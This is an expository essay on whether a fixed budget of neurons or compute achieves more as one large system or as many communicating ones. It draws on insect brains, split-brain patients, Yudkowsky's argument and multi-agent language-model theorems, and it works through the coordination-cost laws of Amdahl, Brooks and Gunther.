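# One large system or many cooperating ones: what capability depends on

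## What the question compares: size, number and connectivity

A given stock of neurons, model parameters or computing power can form one large system or several smaller ones that exchange messages. Biologists compare these arrangements when they compare a large-brained animal with a colony of small-brained ones, and AI developers choose between them when they decide whether to use a bigger language model or a team of smaller ones. Scaling up means using these resources for one system that is larger or computes for longer, and scaling out means using the same resources for more systems. Which approach achieves more seems to depend heavily on the problem, so capability here means how well a system performs on a stated set of tasks under stated limits of time and resources.

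A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An ant is often said to have 250,000, in which case about 344,000 ants have as many neurons as one person. The largest ant colonies have more workers than that, but no colony has learned a language or proved a theorem.

The figure of 250,000 is probably too high, and seems to come from a web page of ant facts rather than a cell count. Godfrey and Gronenberg's *Ant brains* puts the number of brain cells at roughly 50,000 to 150,000, depending on species and body size, so it would take between 570,000 and 1.7 million ants to match one human brain. Their laboratory grinds a brain into an even suspension, stains the cell nuclei, counts a small sample under a microscope and multiplies up. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021) applied this method to 32 species of bees, wasps and ants in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests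 ant brains diverge*. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reports an estimate of about 90,000 cells for one desert harvesting ant, or a little under a million ants per person. The number of neurons is lower still, because the stain described in the method notes of *Data accompanying manuscript* (2021) marks the nuclei of all cells, not only neurons.

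Insect neuron counts are generally uncertain. Stolte gives the fruit fly about 100,000 neurons, while Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted 199,380. An error of that size changes the number of ants in the comparison but does not resolve the puzzle.

Adding up the neurons in an ant colony leaves out other things that affect how much information a brain can process. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019), a study that counted neurons in guppies from large-brained and small-brained breeding lines, lists several: the number of connections, how densely the neurons are packed, the distance between them, and how fast signals travel along their fibres. These all describe relations between neurons, and in a colony those relations exist only within each ant's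 head. The colony's total also includes hundreds of thousands of near-copies of the same circuits, because every worker needs its own for walking and smelling. Gronenberg, in Stolte's article, points out that a small insect may have one or a few neurons for a task to which a human brain devotes thousands.

The total number of connections does not explain the gap either. By common estimates, a honeybee has 960,000 neurons and about a billion synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), and a human brain has about 150 trillion synapses. Some 90,000 honeybees, a few hives' worth, therefore have about as many neurons as a person and about 60 percent as many synapses. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the difference lies in where the connections go, since no synapse in one bee ends on a neuron in another.

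### Counting links

A component is a part that does its own processing and passes results to other parts, such as a brain in a group or a model in a team. Size is the number of basic units in a system, and total size is the sum across all components. Connectivity covers how many units can influence one another directly, how much information passes between them, and how quickly.

The number of components in a system and the connectivity between its units can change while its total size stays the same. A set of *n* units has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a system of a thousand units with every pair linked has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links. If the same units are divided into ten groups of a hundred, with every pair linked inside each group only, each group has 4,950 links and the ten together have 49,500. The total size is unchanged, but there are now ten components instead of one, and about nine-tenths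 of the links are gone. The 450,000 missing links all ran between units in different groups. If each pair of groups then gets one channel for messages, 45 channels replace those 450,000 links, and the number of channels rises quickly as groups are added.

More generally, splitting *N* fully linked units into *k* equal groups leaves roughly 1/*k* of the links. But that is close to a worst case, since real brains are nowhere near fully linked. Wiring takes up space and energy, and 86 billion neurons form about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs, of which at most about one in 25 million has a synapse. If every neuron keeps a fixed number of synapses, dividing the population into groups need not remove any links. It only restricts where each link can end. This is why the bees compare so well on synapse count, and why counting links can miss what is lost by dividing a brain. In a single brain, a signal from any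 neuron can reach almost any other in a modest number of steps, whereas signals can pass between two bees only through behaviour and chemicals.

Artificial neural networks raise a different counting problem, because widening a layer can add connections faster than units. The units are simple calculations arranged in layers, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In a dense layer, every input connects to every unit, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. Doubling both numbers gives four million weights. Two separate layers of the original size also have 2,000 units in total, but only two million weights. A comparison at equal units therefore gives the single wide layer twice as many connections. At equal connections, the separate layers have more units, since four million weights are enough for either one layer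 of 2,000 units or four separate layers with 4,000 units in total. Neither comparison is wrong, but someone who reports that a network of "the same size" did better in one piece needs to say which count they mean.

### Some vocabulary for language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a word. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are weights on the connections between artificial neurons. A parameter count is closer to a count of synapses than to a count of neurons, so it is risky to compare a model's "size" directly with a brain's.

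Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. In bits, a loss of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, training data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations) grow. One common form is

*L*(*N*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α,

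where *N* is the number of parameters, *E* is a floor that no increase in *N* removes, and *A* and α come from fitting the curve to trained models. If α were 0.3, doubling the parameters would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 19 percent.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. An agent is a language model that works in steps, uses tools such as a search engine, and keeps a record of what it has done. A team of agents is two or more agents that exchange messages or have their results combined. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions a program averages.

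Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish a single agent from a team by counting reasoning loops. A system is single-agent if one model instance controls all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even when the model calls tools or criticises its own drafts. They also note that there is no settled counterpart to the scaling law for adding agents. One research group reported that performance follows an S-shaped curve as agents are added, and another found no significant universal pattern.

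### "One system" is a matter of degree

A neuron in the brain typically has hundreds or thousands of synapses, and billions of neurons signal in parallel on a scale of milliseconds. The brain's two hemispheres communicate mainly through a bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum. Surgeons sometimes cut it to relieve severe epilepsy, and the results are unusually direct evidence of what happens when a single system loses its main internal channel.

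Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) recount a classic demonstration in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. A patient whose corpus callosum has been fully cut sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, received only the right-hand word, so the patient reports "dog". The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire. Each hemisphere processes its own input correctly, but neither combines the two words into "hotdog".

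Their study compared three patients whose callosum had been completely cut with one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of it at the back. Each task had a version that one hemisphere could do alone and a version that needed both. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the matching finger on the same hand or, in the two-hemisphere version, on the other hand. The researchers counted it as disconnection when a patient scored above chance on the first version but only at chance on the second. Based on standard maps of the callosum, they expected BT to transfer only visual information between the hemispheres. The three other patients showed disconnection, but BT showed none in any domain.

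The evidence does not establish that a very thin channel is enough to make one system out of two. The study includes only one such patient, his first tests came almost six years after his operation, and his brain may have reorganised in the meantime. The tasks also require little information to pass through the channel. Picking out one finger of five takes about 2.3 bits, which a narrow connection can carry without carrying everything that the whole callosum once did.

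Simple signals can still cross between the brain's hemispheres after the corpus callosum is completely cut, but they take longer. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, a meta-analysis of about fifty years of patient data, estimates the crossing time from reaction times. A person presses a button on seeing a flash, sometimes with the hand on the same side as the flash and sometimes with the other, and the difference in speed indicates how long the signal takes to cross. After a complete cut, the estimate is between 36 and 61 milliseconds, longer than in healthy people. Because the hemispheres are still connected, though less and more slowly, they don't clearly count as either one system or two.

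People talking to each other have a much narrower channel. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading the same 15 texts aloud in translation. They multiplied each speaker's syllables per second by the average information per syllable in that speaker's language. Five bits per syllable corresponds to a choice between 32 possible next syllables, and 8 bits to a choice between 256 (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). Speakers of languages with less information per syllable spoke faster, and the information rate averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

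At that rate an hour of uninterrupted speech carries about 140,000 bits, or under 18 kilobytes. The true figure for conversation is plausibly lower. The speakers had rehearsed, the calculation leaves out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, and the estimate of information per syllable accounts for patterns within words but not for how the surrounding sentence makes the next word easier to guess.

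A different measure gives an even lower rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who put the flow of information that changes the outcome of a task at about 10 bits per second across typing, movement, perception and memory. In typing, for example, the measure counts which key a person hits but not how hard they hit it. If that is right, part of the limit on human groups lies in the people rather than in speech, and a faster link between two people might help less than expected.

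Suppose a language model that communicates with others through text has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and its internal state at one position in the text consists of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each. The state takes 128,000 bits to store, while the next token the model writes carries at most 17. The stored bits overstate the useful information, since many of the numbers will be redundant. The model can also write a longer message, but it would need about 7,500 tokens to send as many bits as the state contains. Kim and colleagues describe the consequence for teams as an unavoidable "coordination tax", because a single agent keeps one continuous record that it can consult at every later step, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it in the process.

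Physical separation matters much less than this. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips, often with enough equipment to fill several buildings, and still count each as one model. Some chips hold different parts of the network and pass its internal states along. Others hold copies that process different text and pool their corrections to the weights. The chips exchange this information at every step, and apart from rounding, the result is the same as a single enormous chip would produce. Two copies of a model that run on the same chip and send each other paragraphs are less closely connected than two of these chips at opposite ends of a hall.

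A workable rule is to treat parts as one system to the extent that each can use the others' internal states before it takes its next step, and as several to the extent that they must first summarise those states for each other. Some arrangements fall in between, such as separate models that researchers have set up to exchange internal states instead of text.

### What to hold equal

A matched budget gives both sides the same total of some named resource. There are at least six candidates, and they favour different sides.

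| Budget | What it counts | Side it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Neurons, or units in a network's layers | One system, which can have more links among the same units |
| Connections | Synapses or weights | Several systems, which get more units for the same number of links |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations during training | Copies of one trained model, since copying needs no further training |
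| Running compute | Operations or tokens spent on the task itself | One system, since a team also pays for its messages |
| Elapsed time | Minutes from start to finish | A team, if parts of the work can proceed side by side |
| Money | Everything with a price | Either, depending on prices |

Suppose a question requires searching four archives, and each search takes an agent 10 minutes and 10,000 tokens. A single agent searches them in turn, keeps the findings in its context window, and answers after 40 minutes and 40,000 tokens. A team of four agents searches all the archives at once, then takes another 5 minutes and 20,000 tokens to compare notes and agree on an answer. It finishes after 15 minutes and 60,000 tokens.

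Which system does better depends on the budget and the price of tokens, even when the archives and the method of working stay the same. With a limit of 20 minutes, the team answers the question, while the single agent reads only half the material. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the single agent answers it, while the team reads everything but has no tokens left to combine what it found. A money budget gives the same result as the token budget if the team and the single agent pay the same price per token. But if the team can use a smaller model that searches just as well at a quarter of the price, its 60,000 tokens cost as much as 15,000 of the single agent's, and the team does better again.

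Copies also make size harder to measure. Four agents that run on the same model share one set of parameters. Their total size is four times that of the single agent if we count every running copy, but the same if we count only the parameters developers had to train. This ambiguity doesn't arise for an ant colony, because each ant has to grow its own brain.

Kim and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for giving teams and single agents different prompts, tools or computing budgets, so that nobody could tell which difference produced the result. Their own experiments keep all three the same across 260 configurations. They also cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that agents consume 15 times more tokens. If a team uses that many more tokens than the single agent it is compared with, the extra tokens alone could explain a win. The only way to find out would be to test a single agent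 with the same token allowance as the team.

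## The argument that dividing a system can only lose

According to one argument, a single system can do whatever several smaller ones can, so dividing it will at best change nothing. If sound, this would settle the comparison without measurements of real systems. Yudkowsky (2013), an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an informal version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* while considering how much a machine could gain by reinvesting its computing power in its own improvement. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy that grows by copying human-level minds. Yudkowsky thought copying was the least promising use of the computing power, compared with making minds faster, larger or better designed.

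### From processors to minds

Yudkowsky's reasoning takes up only a couple of paragraphs. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. A fast processor can simulate several slow ones working in parallel, but several slow ones cannot always simulate a fast one.
2. Splitting a processor into ten parts with limited communication between them never improves its performance on any problem, and makes it considerably worse on many.
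3. Minds resemble processors in both respects.
4. So a given amount of computing power usually achieves more in faster or larger minds than in a greater number of minds.

He presents the two claims about processors as general truths of computer science and offers little more than the word "similarly" to connect processors to minds.

To check the claim about speed, suppose one processor performs ten operations per microsecond and ten others perform one each. Given ten separate jobs, the fast processor can spend a tenth of its time on each and finish as soon as the ten slow ones would. But if the only job is a chain of a thousand operations, each needing the result of the one before, the fast processor takes 100 microseconds and the slow ones take 1,000, because only one of them can work at a time. The fast processor needs enough memory to hold all ten jobs and loses some time switching between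 them, but the extra memory and time are usually small.

Making a brain larger does not make it faster, however. Neurons fire around a hundred times per second, so anything a person does within a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons take part in each step. The case for size therefore rests on the claim that splitting a processor can only reduce what it can do. This is true because an undivided processor can behave as if it were divided. If ten parts can solve a problem while exchanging only a few messages, the original processor can run the same procedure and leave its extra connections unused. It can also run procedures that need those connections.

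Yudkowsky's informal ranking is quantity < (size, speed) < quality, where quality means better methods of thinking. He has some evidence for putting quality at the top. The chess computer Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached about 3,200 on 2.4 billion.

There is much less evidence that size matters more than quantity. Yudkowsky writes that there is "little solid data" on how human intelligence changes with added neurons. His argument from evolution is limited to energy use. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so if our ancestors had gained little from extra thinking, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, saving food. They grew instead, which suggests that the extra tissue was worth the energy it used. But this shows only that larger brains helped to some degree,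 not whether they helped more than a larger number of brains would have.

### Three thought experiments

Yudkowsky offers three comparisons to make the ranking plausible. He thinks ten times as many researchers with brains one-fifth the size would probably not be a net gain on most intellectual problems. On many problems, he expects giving researchers four times the brain size to help significantly more than hiring four times as many. He also says that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He admits in a footnote that the comparisons between researchers involve "considerable handwaving".

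Quadrupling brain size and quadrupling the number of researchers require the same total number of neurons, so that comparison holds the total fixed. But ten brains at one-fifth the normal size contain twice as many neurons as one normal brain. The claim that dividing a system can only lose implies only that these ten cannot beat a single brain of twice the normal size. Yudkowsky goes further and expects them to do no better than one brain of normal size.

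Suppose a group's output is proportional to *n*^*p* × *s*^*q*, where *n* is the number of researchers, *s* is the size of each brain, and *p* and *q* measure the returns on number and size. Quadrupling the size beats quadrupling the number whenever *q* is greater than *p*. But having ten times as many researchers at one-fifth the size multiplies output by 10^*p* / 5^*q*, which is a loss only if *q* is more than about 1.43 times *p*. If ten researchers do ten times the work of one, the larger group produces less only if a fivefold cut in brain size reduces each researcher's output more than tenfold. If ten researchers do only about three times the work of one, a reduction of a bit more than threefold is enough.

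Yudkowsky thinks that adding more minds brings low returns. He writes that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, since the world seems to have changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, when there were far fewer scientists. He grants that research problems may have become harder, and that he knows most fields only from a distance. The formula also leaves out thresholds. By his figures, a brain one-fifth the size of a human's would be slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's, and it might not be able to do the research at all.

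The facts about processors don't even settle how one person with a brain four times the normal size would compare with four ordinary researchers. A programmer can make a large processor act as four small ones, but that person could not become four researchers who read different papers and run different experiments at the same time. Whether they would still outdo the four depends on how well human brain organisation works at that size, which we can't test because no such person exists.

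Human and chimpanzee brains differ in several ways at once. Human brains are about four times as large, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the species comes from how the brain works. He argues that if enlarging an ancestral brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, our evolution would have taken much less time, because the size of an organ can change quickly. Comparing the two species therefore gives evidence that quality matters more than quantity, but very little evidence about the effect of size.

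The comparison between humans and chimpanzees also reflects differences in culture, as Yudkowsky grants. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and they talk, write and build on earlier discoveries. Crediting more of our achievements to numbers and language leaves less to credit to the individual brain. Yudkowsky considers the reply that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even with a device that transferred skills directly between their brains. If so, communication and individual ability are both necessary, and for some problems a group may need some members above a certain level of ability before its size matters. That seems plausible, but it rests on another thought experiment.

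He also gives a contrasting example. Someone who could never understand linear algebra could, with unlimited paper and time, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by following written rules. The person would understand no more than before, but the written results would be von Neumann's. Like neurons in a brain, parts that cannot solve a problem alone may therefore solve it together if they are organised well enough, but adding more chimpanzees doesn't provide that organisation.

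The closest thing to direct evidence in Yudkowsky's paper is a chess game. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played online against a World Team that chose its moves by majority vote, usually of about 5,000 people, and he won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky counts roughly 10¹⁸ synapses on the losing side and 10¹⁴ on the winning side, and thinks the result is not too surprising because the team's members could communicate only through language. But the World Team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, so combining their ideas did help. Many of the voters were also too weak at chess to add much against Kasparov. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and says this weakens the evidence substantially.

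### The same argument as a theorem

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a proof instead of a comparison with processors. The proof compares a language model that answers a question alone with a team of models that answers it by exchanging messages. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context available to the single model, and *M* the team's messages. The team computes its messages from the context, possibly with randomness, so *M* = *g*(*C*). Anyone who already has *C* learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*.

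The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X*) is the average number of bits by which seeing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Here it gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Tran and Kiela then prove the corresponding result for errors. They write *P*ₑ(*X*) for the lowest probability of error that any decision rule can achieve when it sees only *X*. The proof has five steps:

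1. Take any rule by which the team might turn its messages into an answer.
2. Let the single system read the context and generate messages in exactly the way the team would.
3. Let it apply the team's rule to those messages.
4. It now gives each answer with the same probability as the team does, so it is wrong equally often.
5. Since the single system can copy any team in this way but may also have better strategies, its lowest possible error is no higher than the team's: *P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*).

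This is essentially the argument about the undivided processor that behaves as if it were divided.

Suppose the question is whether a shop was open on a certain evening, and both answers are equally likely at the start. The context is three witness reports, each right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. A single system reads all three reports and decides. In the team, one member reads the reports and sends a message to another, who decides from the message alone.

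| What the decider sees | Information about the answer | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| All three reports | 0.59 bits | 10.4% |
| Only the majority verdict | 0.52 bits | 10.4% |
| Only one report | 0.28 bits | 20% |

No message can bring the error below 10.4 percent, because the reader's only evidence comes from the reports. But the majority verdict gives the same error as the full set of reports, so a team with a good summary loses no accuracy on this question.

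The lost information can matter later. Suppose a fourth witness, who is right 90 percent of the time, disagrees with the majority. If the first three were unanimous, the decider should stay with their verdict, since unanimous verdicts are right 98.5 percent of the time. If they split two to one, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and the decider should change sides. A decider who knows only the majority verdict can't tell which case applies.

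Text messages between language models lose the same kind of detail. As *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out, a token leaves out the probabilities that the model gave to the alternatives. Writing and reading messages also takes computation, which *Beyond tokens* estimates at roughly twice the amount needed to generate the message, not counting the receiver's own reasoning.

### What the theorem leaves out

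The proof is correct, but it covers only information, not the work needed to use it. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so anyone who sees the product has, in this sense, complete information about them. Finding them can still take an impractical amount of computing. If a colleague has already found the primes and sends one of them, the message adds no information but saves nearly all of that work.

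*P*ₑ is the lowest error over all possible decision rules, however long they take to run. Tran and Kiela state their conclusion for a fixed budget of reasoning tokens, but no such budget appears in the proof. *PACE* (2026) makes the same point about a closely related result. A model with limited computing power can improve by thinking longer about a context it already has, and exchanging messages is one way to use that extra computation. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a team or a single model does better with the same number of tokens.

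One can try to repair the argument by giving the single system as much computation and memory as the whole team. It could then perform each member's calculations in turn, without having to encode and decode messages. But to copy the team exactly, a language model would have to clear its context window between members, because each member received only its own part of the material. It would then be hard to distinguish from a team whose members take turns on the same machine. The guarantee that dividing a system can only lose depends on the single system being able to imitate any team, which an actual model may not be able to do.

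Tran and Kiela also assume "perfect context utilization", meaning that the single model fully uses everything in its context. Real models miss relevant passages and get distracted by irrelevant ones, especially in long texts. Suppose the witness reports are in a long file and the single model effectively uses only one of them. Its error is then at least 20 percent. Three models that each read one report carefully and pass it on can reduce the error to 10.4 percent.

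Tran and Kiela include this possibility in their theory. They write *C̃* for the damaged version of the context that the model effectively uses. The theorem guarantees that *C* is at least as informative as *M*, but not that *C̃* is. They therefore predict that a team can outperform a single model once the damage is severe enough, and this happened in some of their tests with heavily corrupted text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) objects that they treat the amount of damage as a given instead of deriving it from something like the length of the text. Their theory therefore can't predict how long a document has to be before dividing it becomes worthwhile.

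*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes an extreme example in which researchers split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into a million single steps and had agents vote on each. When each agent saw only what its own step required, the error rate per step stayed flat as the puzzle grew. This shows that seeing less can sometimes help an agent, but not that dividing the puzzle is better for the same amount of computation, because the voting used extra.

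Teams can misuse information as well. The theorem compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the messages, and a real team may fall short of both. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates the information that agents lose in communication from their failures to select and use the evidence they receive, and finds that language models can struggle even with complete messages. A single model's poor use of its context is therefore a reason to prefer a team only if the team does better with its messages.

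The theorem also requires every message to come from the context that the single system already has. If the members of a team can each question another witness, they may know things that the single system does not. With two more witnesses, equally reliable and independent, the lowest possible error falls from 10.4 to 5.8 percent. *PACE* states the general condition by separating what all agents see, *X*_shared, from what each sees privately, *X*₁ to *X*_K. The messages can add information beyond the shared context only if

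*I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*_K | *X*_shared) > 0,

that is, only if the private observations say something about the answer that the shared context does not.

A single system that receives all five reports is again at least as good as the team. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites the general result that a network receiving no new signals from outside cannot beat a central decision-maker who has all the information and uses it ideally. But getting all the observations to one place may be slow or impossible. Foraging ants can search many places at once, which a single animal with as many neurons as the whole colony could not do. A language model that can use tools is less restricted because it can often collect the same observations one after another, though this may take longer.

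Elapsed time doesn't appear in the theorem either. In the earlier example of the four archives, the team took 15 minutes and the single agent 40. The theorem would still favour the single agent, because that agent eventually reads everything the team does. Yudkowsky would presumably suggest a faster processor, but one is not always available. He notes that individual processors had hardly become faster since 2004, and that research organisations hire more people because nobody can hire a researcher with a brain three times the normal size. In a scenario he considers less likely, large machines have to split into parts because their internal connections cannot carry enough information.

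Dividing a system cannot improve the best achievable result if the single system and the team have the same evidence, enough computation and enough time, and the single system can take any form, including an imitation of the team. This does not support the stronger claims about researchers with larger or smaller brains, which depend on how quickly ability rises with size. But it helps in interpreting experiments. When a team beats a single model on the same evidence, either the team used more of some resource or the single model used what it had poorly, and a careful experiment should show which.

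## How coordination costs grow with the number of parts

An ideal single system does at least as well as a team with the same evidence and resources, but the gap may be tiny or enormous, depending partly on the team's size. Some work cannot be divided. Messages take time, and the number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of members. Whoever combines the results can read only so many, and members often make the same mistakes. Each of these limits has a simple formula, and a recent model of voting agents combines lost messages, limited reading and shared mistakes into one condition for when a team is worth the resources it uses.

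### Work that cannot be divided

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go on steps that nobody can share. A hundred workers can split the other 90 hours and finish that part in 54 minutes, but the 10 hours remain. The whole job takes 10.9 hours, so the hundred are about 9.2 times as fast as one. A thousand workers need 10.09 hours, and no number of workers can get below 10. If σ is the indivisible share of the work, the speed-up from *N* workers is

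1 / (σ + (1 − σ)/*N*) = *N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1)),

and its ceiling is 1/σ.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM, although his paper contains no formula. In that paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), he argued against colleagues who expected the next big advances to come from connecting many computers. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as organising data, and this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a dedicated machine might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, it alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential speed. Real problems also divide unevenly, and he estimated that irregular boundaries and similar complications would make a parallel machine perform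 roughly three to ten times worse than on a tidy version of the same problem.

Amdahl also compared scaling up with scaling out. Putting twice the hardware into one computer should give about four times the performance, according to a statistical fit to the computers of the day. Two processors that share a memory need about 2.2 times the hardware, because of the extra switching, and deliver only about 1.8 times the performance, because they sometimes wait for each other. But the case for the single machine depends heavily on that fourfold return, which comes from computers of the 1960s. A buyer today may not have that option, because individual processors have hardly become faster since 2004, as Yudkowsky noted.

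Twenty-one years later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The indivisible share of his three programs was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. His explanation was that people usually use a bigger machine to solve a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem sooner. They might simulate a physical system in finer detail, for example, and the added work is mostly divisible. If σ′ is the indivisible share of the time on the parallel machine, the speed-up of *N* processors over one processor solving the same bigger problem is *N* − σ′(*N* − 1). A hundred workers who spend a tenth of their time on indivisible steps therefore get through 90.1 times as much work as one.

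The two formulas are consistent. In the bigger job, the indivisible steps are only about 0.1 percent of what a lone worker would have to do, and Amdahl's law with the exact figure also gives a speedup of 90.1. The gain from adding workers depends on whether the task can grow. Ants can search a larger area and agents can search more archives, but a team proving a particular theorem has a fixed task.

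Amdahl's law looks worse when measured in paid hours. If the hundred workers in the first example are all paid until the job is finished, it takes 1,090 paid hours instead of 100. A single worker who was ten times as fast would finish in 10 hours, sooner than any number of ordinary workers could. The law also ignores the time workers spend talking to each other, so *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an upper bound on the speed-up of agent teams.

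### Messages and the number of pairs

Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating. If each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, the coordination effort grows with the number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* parts. In his example, reproduced on the quotation page *Fred Brooks*, three workers need three times as much communication as two, and four need six times as much.

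Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks considered it an outrageous oversimplification, according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. Communication was only part of his reasoning, since newcomers also need time to learn the project.

Suppose five programmers have 10 person-months of work left and would finish in two months. Their manager hires five more, who produce nothing for two months and each take up half the time of an experienced colleague. After two months the team has done only 5 person-months of work. All ten members are now productive and need another half month to do the rest, so the project finishes half a month late. But with 50 person-months of work left, the same five newcomers would shorten the project from 10 months to 6.5. Whether hiring delays a project therefore depends on how much work is left, even before counting the extra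 time a larger team spends communicating.

Data on software teams are harder to interpret. Gote and colleagues, in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), studied 201 GitHub projects and found that output per member fell as teams grew. Output per member was highest in teams of one on six of their eight productivity measures, and at 7 or 19 members on the other two. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four software tools and found the same negative relationship with each.

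Total output can still rise when output per member falls. If doubling a team cuts output per member by 40 percent, the team still produces 20 percent more. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) points out that headcount is a poor measure of labour in open-source projects, where a core team may write up to 90 percent of the code and many people contribute only once. A project that attracts more casual contributors will have lower average output per member even if nobody has slowed down.

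*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* argues the opposite, that the output of open-source teams grows more than proportionally with their size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes an earlier study that also found this effect, though it was weaker in teams of more than ten. These studies observed existing projects, some of which may have attracted more people because they were already doing well. They don't show how the same project would have done with a different number of people.

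Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a cost for pairwise exchange to Amdahl's law. Output relative to one worker becomes

*N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1)).

Gunther calls this the universal scalability law and first published it in 1993, according to Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability*. Here σ represents waiting for anything that only one worker can use at a time, and κ represents the work of keeping everyone's copy of shared information consistent. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law and output levels off as workers join, but if κ is above zero, output peaks at *N* = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls.

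With σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001, the peak is near 31 workers. A job that takes one worker 100 hours then takes the following times, in hours:

| Workers | Own share of the work | Waiting | Keeping up with the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 15.4 |
| 31 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 99.9 | 105.0 |

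As a team grows, each worker has a smaller share of the job but more colleagues to coordinate with. A hundred workers take slightly longer than ten to finish the job, and a thousand take longer than one.

The size of κ depends on the task. Gunther lists parallel text search among the tasks with neither cost, because the searchers only read. An online reservation system is among the worst cases, because many users change the same records. By the same reasoning, a team of agents that searches separate archives should have a much smaller κ than one whose members all edit the same program.

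The formula can't show where the peak will be for a new kind of team without measurements, because σ and κ come from fitting the curve to measurements of a particular system. This holds even if the formula is "universal" in the sense Gunther argues for, that any model of how computing systems scale must contain it at least as a limiting case. The pairwise term also assumes that everyone deals with everyone else. A team of 31 has 465 pairs, but it needs only 30 channels if its members report only to a leader, who then has to read all the reports.

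### Limited attention

A language model's context window limits how much it can read, much as time limits a human leader. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) points out that a model with a window of *W* tokens can combine at most *W*/*m* messages of *m* tokens each. A window of 100,000 tokens, for example, fits 50 reports of 2,000 tokens each. A larger budget doesn't raise this limit. Shorter reports allow the model to combine more of them, but each report leaves out more information.

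A bigger team therefore needs a hierarchy, in which some members summarise groups of reports for others to combine. With 50 reports per combiner, two layers can serve 2,500 agents and three layers 125,000. No combiner reads more than before, but each agent's findings pass through several summaries before reaching the top.

Liu and colleagues calculate how quickly a yes-or-no answer loses accuracy when agents only pass it along. They measure accuracy as the margin over chance, which is twice the probability of being right, minus one. A coin toss has a margin of 0, and an answer that is always right has a margin of 1. If 5 percent of messages arrive with the answer reversed, each hand-off multiplies the margin by 0.9, so less than half of it remains after seven hand-offs. Hand-offs can still be worthwhile if agents add something, for example by looking up a fact or checking a calculation.

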